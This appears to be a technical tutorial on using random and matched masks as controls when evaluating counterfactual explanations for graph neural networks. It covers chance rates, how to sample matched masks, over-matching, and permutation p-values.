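# Random and heuristic masks as controls for graph counterfactual explanations

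## Counterfactual explanations on graphs and why they need a chance-level comparison

A counterfactual explanation of a model's output is a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. When the input is a graph, such as a molecule or a social network, the change is usually the deletion of a few nodes or edges. The set of nodes or edges to delete is called a mask. An explainer is a method for selecting a mask that accounts for the output. Random and heuristic masks serve as controls, and are chosen by chance or by a simple rule such as "take the edges nearest the target". If deleting control masks changes the output about as often as deleting the explainer's mask does, the change in output is poor evidence for the explanation.

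### Graphs and the models that read them

A graph consists of nodes and edges, which join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a social network, they are people and friendships. Two matrices usually represent a graph of n nodes. The adjacency matrix A is an n-by-n table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers per node, which for an atom might encode the element.

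A graph neural network takes A and X as input and updates each node from its neighbours. Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei (2025), in *COMBINEX*, describe the update in roughly this form:

new vector of u = σ( AGG(current vectors of u's neighbours), current vector of u )

AGG combines several vectors into one, for example by taking a sum, a mean or a weighted average, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Every layer repeats this step. A classifier then uses the final vectors to label either a single node (such as whether an account is fraudulent) or the whole graph (such as whether a molecule is toxic).

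Each layer of a graph neural network carries information across one edge, so a network with L layers can use only nodes within L hops of the node it is classifying. Any explanation of the node's label, and any random control, must come from that neighbourhood. The size of this neighbourhood varies greatly. In the paper that introduced CF-GNNExplainer, Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021) trained three-layer networks on three synthetic benchmarks. The average neighbourhood held 19 edges in one benchmark and 1,106 in another, so deleting three edges would remove about a sixth of the first but well under 1% of the second.

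### The smallest change that alters the output

Let f be the trained model, x the original input and d a measure of distance between inputs. The counterfactual x′ is the closest input that receives a different prediction:

x′ = argmin over z of d(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x)

The explanation is the difference between x′ and x. For models that output a number rather than a class, *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) replaces the condition f(z) ≠ f(x) with a requirement that the two predictions differ by at least a threshold t.

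When deletion is the only edit, z is the original graph with some of the 1s in A turned to 0, and d is the number of edges deleted. Trying every set of deletions is feasible only for small graphs, because a neighbourhood of 1,106 edges contains about 225 million sets of three. Explainers therefore approximate. Lucic and colleagues give each edge a continuous weight and use gradient descent to minimise the sum of a term that rewards a changed prediction and a term that penalises deletions. At each step they round the weights to "keep" or "delete", and at the end they return the smallest mask found that changed the prediction, though a smaller one may exist.

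An explainer that can only delete edges cannot reach every counterfactual. In the Tree-Cycles benchmark, the task is to distinguish graphs with a cycle from graphs without one, and deleting edges cannot create a cycle in a tree. In *Beyond Edge Deletion*, De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) found that CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 50% of the graphs in this benchmark. These graphs were all trees, and after the edits the model labelled them as containing a cycle although they still had none. De Sanctis and colleagues attribute this to the edited graphs being unlike those in the model's training data. Their explainer, XPlore, which can also add edges and alter node features, changed the prediction for every graph.

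Much of the work on explaining graph neural networks looks instead for a subgraph that is enough by itself to reproduce the prediction. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) defines an explanation as necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if it leads to the original prediction on its own. An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary when the input contains redundant evidence. Suppose a model classifies a molecule as mutagenic whenever it contains a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens), and a particular molecule has two of these groups. Each group is sufficient but not necessary, so a counterfactual has to break both.

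Lucic and colleagues point out that methods that return a subgraph need the user to fix its size in advance, whereas a counterfactual search determines the size separately for each input. A fair control therefore has to match that size for each input.

### Scores, and a warning about "fidelity"

Validity is the fraction of input graphs for which the edit changes the model's prediction, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). Prado-Romero and colleagues also call it correctness. Explanation size is the number of nodes or edges that the explanation changes. Graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of a series of additions and deletions that turns the original graph into the counterfactual. It equals explanation size if the only edits are edge deletions and each has a cost of one.

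Sparsity relates the size of the edit to the size of the graph, but authors define it differently. Lucic and colleagues in effect measure the share of edges kept, so a value near 1 is good. De Sanctis and colleagues divide the number of changes by the size of the original graph, so a value near 0 is good. This second measure can exceed 1 because added edges count as changes. On COX2, a set of 467 drug-like molecules, XPlore's edits averaged 7.7 times the size of the original structure.

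Edit size and validity mean little when read separately. One method that Prado-Romero and colleagues tested on BBBP, a set of about 2,000 molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, returned the original molecules unchanged, so its edit distance and validity were both zero.

The term "fidelity" needs the most care because papers define it differently. A fidelity of 0.2 is good under the convention used by Lucic and colleagues and in *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (2023), but weak under that of *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021). The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines two kinds of fidelity, and whether 0.2 is good depends on which one is reported.

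| Work | What "fidelity" measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Lucic and colleagues; *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* | Share of nodes whose prediction stays the same after the edit (one minus validity) | Low |
| *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* | Fall in the model's confidence after removing the explanation | High |
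| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, "Fidelity+" | Fall in accuracy or predicted probability after removing the explanation | High |
| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, "Fidelity−" | The same fall after keeping only the explanation | Low |
| Prado-Romero and colleagues; De Sanctis and colleagues | Whether the model was right before the edit (1 or 0) minus whether it is right after | High |

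*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) still uses both Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, comparing all methods at equal sparsity. Of the two, Fidelity+ is relevant to counterfactuals because it concerns removal.

The definition in the last row uses the true label, which makes it awkward for studying what a model depends on. De Sanctis and colleagues trained a model on MSRC, an image dataset with 20 classes, that was right only 42% of the time. XPlore changed every one of the model's predictions but scored a fidelity of only 0.42, because this measure counts a change only where the original prediction was correct. Validity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the true label.

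### What chance alone achieves

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with one nitro group attached. Excluding bonds to hydrogen, it has nine bonds: six in the ring, one from the ring to the nitrogen, and two from the nitrogen to the oxygens. A hypothetical model classifies a molecule as mutagenic exactly when it contains a complete nitro group attached to a carbon. Nitro groups are a known cause of mutagenicity, and researchers often check whether explainers identify them. Here, an explainer selects the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and deleting them changes the model's prediction.

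That sounds convincing until one works out what a random pair of bonds would have done. Three of the nine bonds are critical, in the sense that losing any of them changes the prediction. A random pair avoids all three with probability 15/36, so 58% of random pairs change the prediction too. For random sets of three bonds the figure is 76%. In general, if a graph has m edges, of which c are critical, a random mask of k edges changes the prediction with probability

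1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

If the same nitro group is in a molecule with 60 bonds, the chance rate for pairs drops to just under 10%. The explanation and the changed prediction are the same as before, but the evidence for the explanation is much stronger. If the prediction for nitrobenzene also depends on the ring being intact, all nine bonds are critical. Deleting any one of them changes the prediction, so the change gives no reason to prefer the nitrogen–oxygen bonds to any others. The explanation in the original case was correct, but a wrong one would probably have passed the test too.

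Real models come with no list of critical edges, so the chance rate has to be measured, and it varies widely between datasets. De Sanctis and colleagues tested a method that perturbs edges at random. It changed the prediction for none of the molecules in the AIDS dataset, 3% in MUTAG and 70% in COX2, and for 96% of the graphs in MSRC. A validity of 60% would therefore be far above chance on MUTAG but below chance on COX2. CF-GNNExplainer reached 22% on COX2, and its successful edits altered about 76% of the structure, compared with 9% for successful random edits.

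Prado-Romero and colleagues found a similar spread with a different procedure. They picked 5% of all node pairs at random, deleted the edge where there was one and added an edge where there was none. This changed the prediction for 85% of the BBBP molecules, 55% of the Tree-Cycles graphs and none of the brain-activity graphs in an autism dataset. The classifier for the brain graphs was a rule about a few specific regions, so random edits would seldom affect it. On BBBP, the random edits changed the prediction more often than two explainers designed for molecules, MACCS (40%) and MEG (51%). Some of that advantage probably comes from making more changes, since the random edits had an average edit distance of 31, in molecules that average 26 bonds, while MACCS averaged 11.

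Comparing masks of different sizes can also hide a real difference between methods. On the AIDS molecules, Giorgi and colleagues report a validity of 45.8% both for random edge changes and for CF-GNNExplainer, so on validity alone the explainer is no better than random changes. But it changed 8% of the edges and the random method changed 29%, so we can infer little from the tie about how random masks of the explainer's size would have done.

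A matched random control is a random mask that shares the explanation's size and any other stated property. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* comes close to this by comparing seven explainers with random edge scores at the same sparsity, so that each marks 30% of the input as important. On BA-2Motifs, a synthetic benchmark, removing the part marked by GNNExplainer lowers the predicted probability by 0.497, while removing a random selection lowers it by 0.490. On BBBP, random selection lowers it by 0.121, more than the explainers GNNExplainer (0.106) and GNN-LRP (0.086), while the best explainer, SubgraphX, reaches 0.452. Most explainers in the survey beat random selection on most datasets, but a reader needs the random row to tell which ones.

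### Three meanings of "baseline"

The literature uses "baseline" and "randomisation test" for procedures that test different things. A random mask keeps the trained model and the input graph fixed and varies only which nodes or edges are deleted. It tests whether a particular set matters more to this model than comparable sets.

A randomised-weight test keeps the input fixed and replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the explainer returns much the same explanation as before, that explanation depends little on what the model learned. The test checks the explainer but does not give a chance rate for any particular mask.

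In attribution methods, which divide credit for a prediction among the input features, a baseline is a neutral input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: all zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data, or an input suited to the data type, such as a blurred image. The method divides the difference between the predictions for the real and neutral inputs among the features. The neutral input is part of how the method defines importance, so an explanation cannot perform better or worse than it.

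Neutral values affect random controls in one way, because an experimenter can "remove" part of a graph either by setting the features of the chosen nodes to zero or by deleting their edges. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* notes that a node with zeroed features still passes messages along its edges, and its experiments block the edges for that reason. An explanation that deletes edges is not comparable to a control that zeroes features, even if both cover the same number of nodes.

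## Drawing random node, edge and joint masks that match an explanation

To draw a random control, an experimenter chooses a pool of nodes or edges, the number to remove, and any restrictions on which sets are allowed. These choices can greatly change the chance rate. In the node-classification version of Tree-Cycles, a model labels nodes by whether they belong to a cycle of six edges. In Lucic and colleagues' model, the neighbourhood that can affect a node's prediction holds 19 edges on average. Three random edges from a neighbourhood of that size include at least one of the six cycle edges with probability 0.70. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) reports that the whole graph has 971 edges. If the experimenter draws the three edges from the whole graph, the probability falls to 0.018, and 94% of the masks lie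 entirely outside the neighbourhood and cannot affect the prediction, so almost any explainer would beat this control.

### Edge masks

The basic control for an explanation that deletes k edges is a uniform random choice of k edges, meaning that every set of k edges in the pool is equally likely. One way to draw it is as follows:

1. List the edges that could affect the output. For a node's label, these are the edges in the node's neighbourhood.
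2. Give each edge an independent random number between 0 and 1.
3. Sort the edges by this number and delete the k edges with the highest values.

The "Random Edges" baseline in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) consists of random scores like these. One set of scores yields a mask of every size, which makes it easy to plot the output against k. However, the masks are nested, so results at different sizes are not independent.

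Two shortcuts give masks of the wrong size. If the experimenter draws three edges from 12 and can pick the same edge twice, 24% of the masks contain fewer than three different edges. Deleting each edge independently with probability 1/4 removes three edges on average, but exactly three only 26% of the time. (The random baseline of Lucic and colleagues does not fix the size either.)

### The chance of hitting a relevant edge

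Suppose the pool has 12 edges, the model's prediction depends on three of them, and the explanation deletes three edges. Of the 220 sets of three edges, 84 contain none of the relevant ones, so by the formula given earlier, a random mask includes at least one relevant edge with probability 1 − 84/220 ≈ 0.62. Only one set contains all three, so a random mask matches it with probability 1/220, or about 0.005.

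In general, if c of the m edges are relevant, a random mask of k edges contains exactly j relevant ones with probability

C(c, j) · C(m − c, k − j) / C(m, k)

For the 12-edge graph, this gives:

| Relevant edges in the mask | Number of masks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 108 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.005 |

The chance rate depends on how the model combines the three relevant edges. If removing any one of them changes the prediction, 62% of random masks succeed, so a successful explanation is weak evidence. If two must be removed, 13% succeed. If each edge can support the prediction alone, all three must be removed, and fewer than 1 in 200 random masks succeed.

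In a large pool, the chance rate is low even when a single hit is enough. BA-Shapes, another benchmark that Lucic and colleagues used, consists of small house-shaped motifs attached to a random network. Each motif has six edges, and the average neighbourhood has 1,106. The probability that three random edges include at least one motif edge is about 0.016, and all three fall inside the motif about once in 11 million draws. The cycle in Tree-Cycles also has six edges, but the chance of a hit there was 0.70. These figures assume that only the motif matters. If a trained model also responds to other edges, the true chance rate is higher.

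Knowledge graphs, which store facts as typed links between entities, probably resemble BA-Shapes in this respect. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) notes that only a small subset of the edges helps to answer a given query, so random removal mostly affects uninformative ones. An explainer can therefore beat a uniform control just by finding roughly the right part of the graph.

### Counting and removing edges in the same way

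"Three edges" can mean different things because some programs count an undirected edge once and others count it twice. Villia and colleagues count 2,055 edges in BA-Shapes, but Lucic and colleagues list 4,100, presumably because they count each edge once in each direction. Lucic and colleagues' neighbourhood figures, however, seem to count each edge only once. An average neighbourhood in Tree-Cycles has about 19 nodes and 19 edges. Connecting 19 nodes takes at least 18 edges, so double counting would give at least 36.

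The unit of deletion matters because most graph neural networks treat an undirected edge as two one-way connections, or arcs. If an explanation deletes three of 12 edges, it removes six of 24 arcs. A control that deletes six random arcs removes both directions of only 0.65 edges on average. Most of the edges it touches still carry messages one way, so it does less damage than the explanation despite deleting the same number of arcs.

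*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that the method of removal matters too. One method deletes the edge from the graph, and the model recalculates everything that depends on the graph's structure. The other leaves the edge in place but sets its message to zero. Suppose a node averages messages from three neighbours, giving each a weight of 1/3. Deleting two of the edges raises the third neighbour's weight to 1, while setting their messages to zero leaves it at 1/3.

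They prove that the two methods of removal give identical outputs in networks that simply add up messages, such as the graph isomorphism network (GIN). The outputs can differ in a graph convolutional network (GCN), which scales messages by node degree, and in GATv2, which weights them by attention. To see how much this matters in practice, Di Mauro and colleagues built two rankings of the arcs for each model, one for each method, and scored both rankings under both methods. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and model, each ranking caused the larger change in output under the method it was built for. When they ranked whole edges instead of single arcs, this was true of all 11.

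An experimenter who deletes the explanation's edges but blocks messages along the control's edges is partly comparing methods of removal. Using the same method for both avoids this, but the margin over random masks may still depend on which method is used, because an explainer built around one can lose some of its advantage under the other. Unless the study's purpose settles which method is right, it seems best to run the comparison once with each.

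Hypergraphs, in which a single hyperedge can join any number of nodes, make the problem of units more obvious. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei, 2026) describes one explainer that removes the target node from selected hyperedges and another that deletes whole hyperedges. In the paper's Mushroom dataset, a hyperedge joins 136 nodes on average, so a single edit by the second explainer changes much more of the hypergraph than a single edit by the first.

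The pools from which masks are drawn also differ. Every node in Mushroom belongs to exactly five hyperedges, and the first explainer removes an average of 2.6 memberships in one test. A matched control would therefore remove about half of a node's memberships. Random masks might well succeed often at that rate, even though removing two or three memberships sounds like a small edit.

### Node masks

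A random node mask removes r nodes, drawn uniformly from the pool, and every edge attached to any of them. For node classification, the pool should exclude the target node, since removing it would leave nothing to classify.

Node counts and edge counts are not interchangeable. Suppose a graph has 10 nodes and 12 edges, and a random mask removes two nodes. An edge survives only if both of its ends survive, which happens with probability C(8, 2) / C(10, 2) = 28/45. Each edge therefore disappears with probability 17/45, and the mask deletes 12 × 17/45, or about 4.5 edges, on average. For a graph with n nodes and m edges, the general formula is

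average number of edges deleted = m · [1 − (n − r)(n − r − 1) / (n(n − 1))]

Setting a two-node explanation against random two-edge masks would give the explanation a large head start.

The average number of deleted edges does not depend on how the edges are arranged, but the spread does. Suppose one of the 10 nodes is a hub joined to all nine others, and the remaining three edges join six of those nine in separate pairs. A random pair of nodes includes the hub one time in five, and then the mask deletes nine or ten of the 12 edges. Otherwise it deletes between two and four. The average is still 4.5, but only the masks that delete four edges come close to it. If the explanation removes two nodes other than the hub, about a fifth of the controls matched to it by node count will delete most of the edges.

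### Joint masks

Some explanations remove both nodes and edges. *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals* (Wang, Chen and Kabir, 2025) compares such an explanation with random node, edge and joint masks, each with the same counts as the explanation. The node masks also remove the attached edges, but the paper does not specify whether those edges count towards the total in the joint masks. This makes a considerable difference in a small graph.

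Suppose an explanation for the graph with 10 nodes and 12 edges removes two nodes and five edges in all. Three of the five edges disappear with the nodes, and the other two lie elsewhere. There are at least three ways to draw a control:

- **Fix the total.** Draw two nodes. If more than five edges disappear with them, discard the draw and start again. Otherwise delete random surviving edges until five have gone. Every control then loses exactly five edges.
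- **Fix the extra edges.** Draw two nodes, delete their edges, and then delete two of the surviving edges. The control loses 6.5 edges on average.
- **Draw separately.** Draw two nodes and five edges from the full lists, and remove both sets. Some of the five edges will be attached to the chosen nodes, so the control loses 7.6 edges on average.

A fourth possibility is that the experimenter misreads "five edges" as five in addition to those lost with the nodes. The control then loses about 9.5 of the 12 edges on average, provided that enough edges remain after the nodes are removed.

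Fixing the total seems the best default because it holds constant how much of the graph is removed, but it favours poorly connected nodes. In the graph with a hub, it rejects every pair that includes the hub, so the controls never test the effect of removing it. Fixing the extra edges keeps all pairs of nodes equally likely but lets the total vary. A paper that uses joint masks should state which rule it follows and report the average number of edges the controls lost.

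### What to match besides size

A random mask the same size as the explanation can still differ from it in incidental ways that affect the output. The table lists six properties that an experimenter may want to match.

| Property | How to draw the control | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Type of node or edge | Draw as many of each type as the explanation removes | Whether these particular items matter more than others of the same type |
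| Degree | Draw from groups of nodes with similar degree | Whether the effect exceeds that of removing equally well-connected nodes |
| Distance to the target | Draw the same number at each distance | Whether the effect exceeds that of removing other items equally near |
| Connectivity | Grow a connected set, or reject disconnected ones | Whether this region matters more than other regions of the same size |
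| Domain validity | Reject or repair unrealistic edits | Whether this edit matters more than other realistic edits |
| Amount of text, if the graph is part of a prompt | Reject masks that remove much more or less text | Whether the content matters, or only the length |

Most of these methods are versions of stratified sampling or rejection sampling. Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups and draws a fixed number from each. It discards no draws, but it works only for properties of single nodes or edges. Rejection sampling draws masks uniformly and discards those that fail some condition, so every acceptable mask is equally likely. It also works for properties of the whole mask, but it discards many draws.

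Type is the easiest property to match. Suppose a knowledge graph contains six software tools and eight files, and an explanation removes two tools and one file. A type-matched control removes two random tools and one random file, which allows 15 × 8 = 120 masks. Drawing any three nodes uniformly allows 364 masks, and only about a third of them have this mix. If removing tools affects the model's output more than removing files, an explanation with two tools could beat the average uniform mask even if its choice of tools were arbitrary. Wang and colleagues add type-matched versions of their random node and joint masks for comparison.

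For degree, an experimenter can sort nodes into bands, such as one edge, two or three edges, and four or more, and draw the same number from each band as the explanation removes. Experiments that compare whole graphs show most clearly why matching degree matters. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compares a neural network wired like a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, with randomly wired networks. When training continued from saved weights, the random network's loss was 0.184 higher after five steps. When both networks started from the same kind of fresh weights, this gap disappeared, but the random network was still slightly more active (by 0.032). When the random network also kept the degree of every node, the difference in activity reversed slightly (−0.011). The connectome's remaining advantage, its lower activity, seems to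 have come from how many connections each node had rather than which nodes they joined.

Degree-preserving rewiring usually works by swapping edges. Two edges, a–b and c–d, become a–d and c–b, so each node keeps the same number of edges. Swapping only edges of the same type also preserves types. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) uses a typed, degree-preserving rewiring as one of its controls, and finds that node scores from the trained model correlate with those from this control at only 0.03 to 0.07. Unlike a deletion mask, rewiring changes the whole graph while keeping its size, but the reason for matching type and degree is the same.

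Distance matters most in node classification. Villia and colleagues include a random baseline for graph classification but not for node classification. They reason that random edits in the target's neighbourhood are much more likely to change the prediction, which makes the baseline less informative. That seems to me a reason to keep the baseline and match it on distance.

In BA-Shapes the average node has about six edges, so a mask of three edges drawn uniformly from a neighbourhood of 1,106 edges includes one of the target's own edges only 1.6% of the time. An explanation that deletes one of the target's edges would beat such masks even if deleting any other edge of the target would have worked just as well. Random masks can be matched on distance by drawing as many edges at each distance from the target as the explanation deletes, where an edge's distance is the number of hops from the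 target to its nearer end.

Whether a random mask should be connected depends on the explainer. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) compares explainers at an equal number of edges. Among them, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score every edge, and their highest-scoring edges may be scattered across the graph, so uniform masks are a reasonable control. SubgraphX and the paper's own method consider only connected sets, so they need connected controls. The control also has to be connected when a procedure turns scattered scores into a connected explanation, as *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) does by adding one edge at a time.

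Rejection sampling is the simplest way to draw connected masks, but it is often too slow. In a ring of 60 edges, only 60 of the roughly 5.5 million sets of five edges are connected, so the program would discard about 91,000 draws for each one it kept. A faster method starts from a random edge and repeatedly adds a random neighbouring edge until the set has k edges, but it does not make all connected sets equally likely. In a chain of four edges, which has three connected pairs, it picks each outer pair with probability 3/8 and the middle pair with probability 1/4. For small graphs, an experimenter can list all the connected sets and choose one uniformly at random.

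Random walks are another option. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) collects subgraphs by walking at random from a starting node, keeping the visited nodes and all edges between them, and dropping duplicates. It starts only from the highest-degree nodes to save memory. This is sensible for explaining whole classes, but a control drawn this way would favour high-degree nodes. The walks have a fixed length but can revisit nodes, so the experimenter would still need to reject subgraphs of the wrong size.

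Deleting a connected mask can still disconnect the rest of the graph. Leaving out hydrogens, nitrobenzene has nine atoms and nine bonds. Connecting nine atoms takes at least eight bonds, so deleting any two splits the molecule, even if the two are adjacent. Disconnecting a graph can itself lead a model to a wrong prediction, so it may be worth also matching the number of pieces that the random mask and the explanation leave behind.

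Domain validity covers rules that come from the subject matter. *VINCENT* (Chuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions about whether two drugs work better together than separately. It requires each region in an explanation to be connected, and if a region contains at least half of a ring, it adds the ring's remaining atoms. A fair control for such a region would follow the same rules. The ring rule can turn three atoms into six, so the experimenter should check the control's size after applying it. Wang and colleagues report that their random masks often left disconnected or biologically implausible graphs, while their explainer's training penalised some kinds of structural damage. A difference between the random masks and the explainer could therefore reflect plausibility as well as the choice of nodes.

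If a language model receives the graph as part of a prompt, removing a node also removes its description. One description might be 5 words long and another 40, so masks that remove the same number of nodes can shorten the prompt by very different amounts. The experimenter can count the tokens (the word fragments that the model processes) that the explanation removes, and reject random masks whose token counts differ from that number by more than, say, 5%.

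*Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations* (2026) shows how length can distort a comparison, although it does not study masks. It compares a graph neural network with a simpler predictor based on a language model's confidence, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over all the data, the graph network scored 0.839, and confidence combined with text length scored 0.840. Among texts of exactly the same length, the graph network no longer had its apparent advantage over confidence alone, scoring 0.806 against 0.817.

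### Controls that are too easy to beat

A control is too easy if it lacks some ordinary property that nearly every candidate explanation has. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) describe a clear case from outside graph learning in *PHYSSAE*. They study neural networks trained to solve physics equations, and look for internal features that correlate with physical quantities, such as the steepness of a wave, across space and time. An obvious control is to shuffle the quantity's values across all the points and recalculate the correlation. Every quantity they tested passed this control, scoring more than five standard deviations above the shuffled versions.

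The quantities vary smoothly from point to point, and so do the features of almost any network, including an untrained one. Two smooth patterns often have some correlation by chance. Shuffling destroys the smoothness, so a shuffled pattern correlates with almost nothing. Passing the test therefore showed only that the quantities were smooth.

Patil and colleagues replaced the shuffled values with a harder control, made up of five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations. A quantity passed if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the scores from these networks. With the best single feature, only 13 of 25 quantities passed. None of the three quantities for the heat equation passed, although the network had solved that equation with an error of 0.1%. This control changes the network rather than the mask, but random masks can also be too easy to beat, as the shuffled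 values were. If an explanation is a connected region beside the target, uniform masks scattered over a large neighbourhood are neither connected nor beside the target, so an arbitrary region that is both might beat them too. An experimenter can check this by scoring a few such regions as if they were explanations. If these regions also beat the random masks, the control is too easy.

### Over-matching

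The opposite error is to match so many properties that the control is nearly identical to the explanation. In the 12-edge example, a uniform mask of three edges hits a relevant edge with probability 0.62. If matching on type, degree and distance leaves only five eligible edges, including the three relevant ones, any mask of three includes at least one relevant edge. If losing one relevant edge changes the prediction, every control succeeds, and even a perfectly correct explanation cannot do better than the controls.

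This happens easily in small molecules. In the earlier nitrobenzene example, the explanation deletes the molecule's only two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, so the only type-matched mask is the explanation itself. Matching the number of pieces instead hardly helps, because only two other pairs of bonds split the molecule into three. Both of those pairs also break the nitro group, so the chance rate rises from 58% to 100%.

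*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) uses a family of random graphs that illustrates the trade-off between matching a real network closely and keeping the comparison random. The first level keeps only the numbers of nodes and edges in the network. The second also keeps the degree of every node, and the third also keeps how many edges join nodes of each pair of degrees. Adding enough levels reproduces the original network, which leaves no random graph to compare it with.

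Matching on the result itself is a subtler form of over-matching. For each feature they tested, Patil and colleagues chose control features whose removal changed the network's solution by about the same overall amount. The comparison therefore cannot show that the tested feature has a larger overall effect, but it can show where the effect falls. The region where the corresponding quantity was largest contained 48–49% of the change from removing the tested features, compared with 21–26% for the controls. Similarly, if an experimenter keeps only random masks that lower the model's confidence as much as the explanation does, the fall in confidence can no longer distinguish those masks from the explanation.

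A control that shares no edges with the explanation can't be a near-copy of it, but outperforming such a control is a much weaker standard than outperforming an ordinary random mask. The comparison tests whether anything outside the explanation could change the prediction. If the explanation in the 12-edge example contains exactly the three relevant edges, the other nine are irrelevant, and such controls never succeed.

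Each added restriction narrows the question being tested, so it helps to report several controls in order of strictness, such as uniform masks, then type-matched masks, then masks matched on both type and degree. For each control, the experimenter should also report the number of possible masks and their average edge overlap with the explanation. A random three-edge mask shares an average of 0.75 edges with a three-edge explanation when there are 12 edges to choose from, and 1.8 when there are five. If the explanation's advantage disappears once a property is matched, and hundreds of masks remain with few overlapping the explanation, that property probably accounts for the advantage. If only a handful of near-copies of the explanation remain, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

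## Testing an explanation against many random draws

Suppose an explainer selects three edges from the earlier pool of 12, and deleting them lowers the model's probability for its original prediction from 0.95 to 0.35. Deleting three random edges lowers it only to 0.65. The explanation has the larger effect, but one random mask is not enough to tell what random masks usually do. For simplicity, assume that deleting each of the three relevant edges lowers the probability by 0.3 and that the other nine have no effect. The explanation then contains two of the three relevant edges.

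### From scores to a p-value

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a score T before looking at any results. Here T is the fall in the probability of the original prediction.
2. Calculate T for the explanation.
3. Draw B random masks that match the explanation in size and any other chosen property.
4. Calculate T for each of them in exactly the same way.
5. Count the draws that score at least as high as the explanation, and call this number b.

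The p-value is then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If 12 of 99 draws lower the probability by 0.6 or more, the p-value is 13/100 = 0.13. This is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the explanation is mostly right.

The null hypothesis is that the explainer's mask is no different from one more draw by the control's procedure. It does not state that the deleted edges have no effect. Nor is p the probability that the explanation is wrong. A small p-value means that few masks of the same kind score as high. (An explainer that has tried hundreds of masks on the model will usually pass, so a fairer opponent for it is the best of equally many random masks.)

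Changing the control changes the null hypothesis. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) show this for brain recordings in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*. Researchers in that field correlate a feature of speech with a listener's brain signals, then repeat the calculation on randomised data. They commonly randomise by shuffling the time points, shifting one signal in time or scrambling its phases, and each method encodes a different null hypothesis. Uniform and type-matched masks also encode different null hypotheses, so a p-value is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies how the masks were drawn.

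### Why the formula adds one

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using b/B, the share of random masks that score at least as high as the explanation, rejects a true null hypothesis too often. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the explanation is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 masks. The probability that b or fewer draws score higher is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). Adding one counts the explanation as one of the masks. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that if the observed case is already in the list of draws, the formula reduces to a plain proportion.

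With 20 draws, b/B is 0.05 or less whenever at most one draw matches or beats the explanation. Under the null hypothesis this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended 5%.

The error is worse with many tests, because b/B can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and they would stay significant after any correction for multiple testing.

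### How many draws to make

The number of draws sets a floor on p:

| Random draws | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which recommends the same formula, notes that the test is valid for any number of draws. Using few draws makes it harder to detect a real advantage. For example, with 19 draws, an explanation that outscores 98% of all matched masks has to beat every draw to reach p = 0.05, which happens 68% of the time. With 99 draws, it can lose to four and still reach 0.05, which happens about 95% of the time.

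Sampling is unnecessary in a small graph. The 12-edge pool has only 220 masks of three edges, so the experimenter can score them all. The p-value is the number of masks that score at least as high as the explanation, including the explanation itself, divided by 220. In the example, 28 masks contain two or more relevant edges, so p = 28/220 ≈ 0.127. An explanation with all three relevant edges would have p = 1/220 ≈ 0.0045.

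Recent work on circuits is a larger example of enumeration. A circuit is a set of a model's internal components, or of the connections between them, to which researchers attribute a particular behaviour. Testing a circuit is much like testing a mask, except that the graph is the model's own computation rather than its input. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) studies language models with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. It covers all 10,296 pairs of heads. In each of five models, exactly one pair scored above 0.9 on the paper's measure of how well a pair accounts for the behaviour, so a random pair would score that high about once in 10,000 draws.

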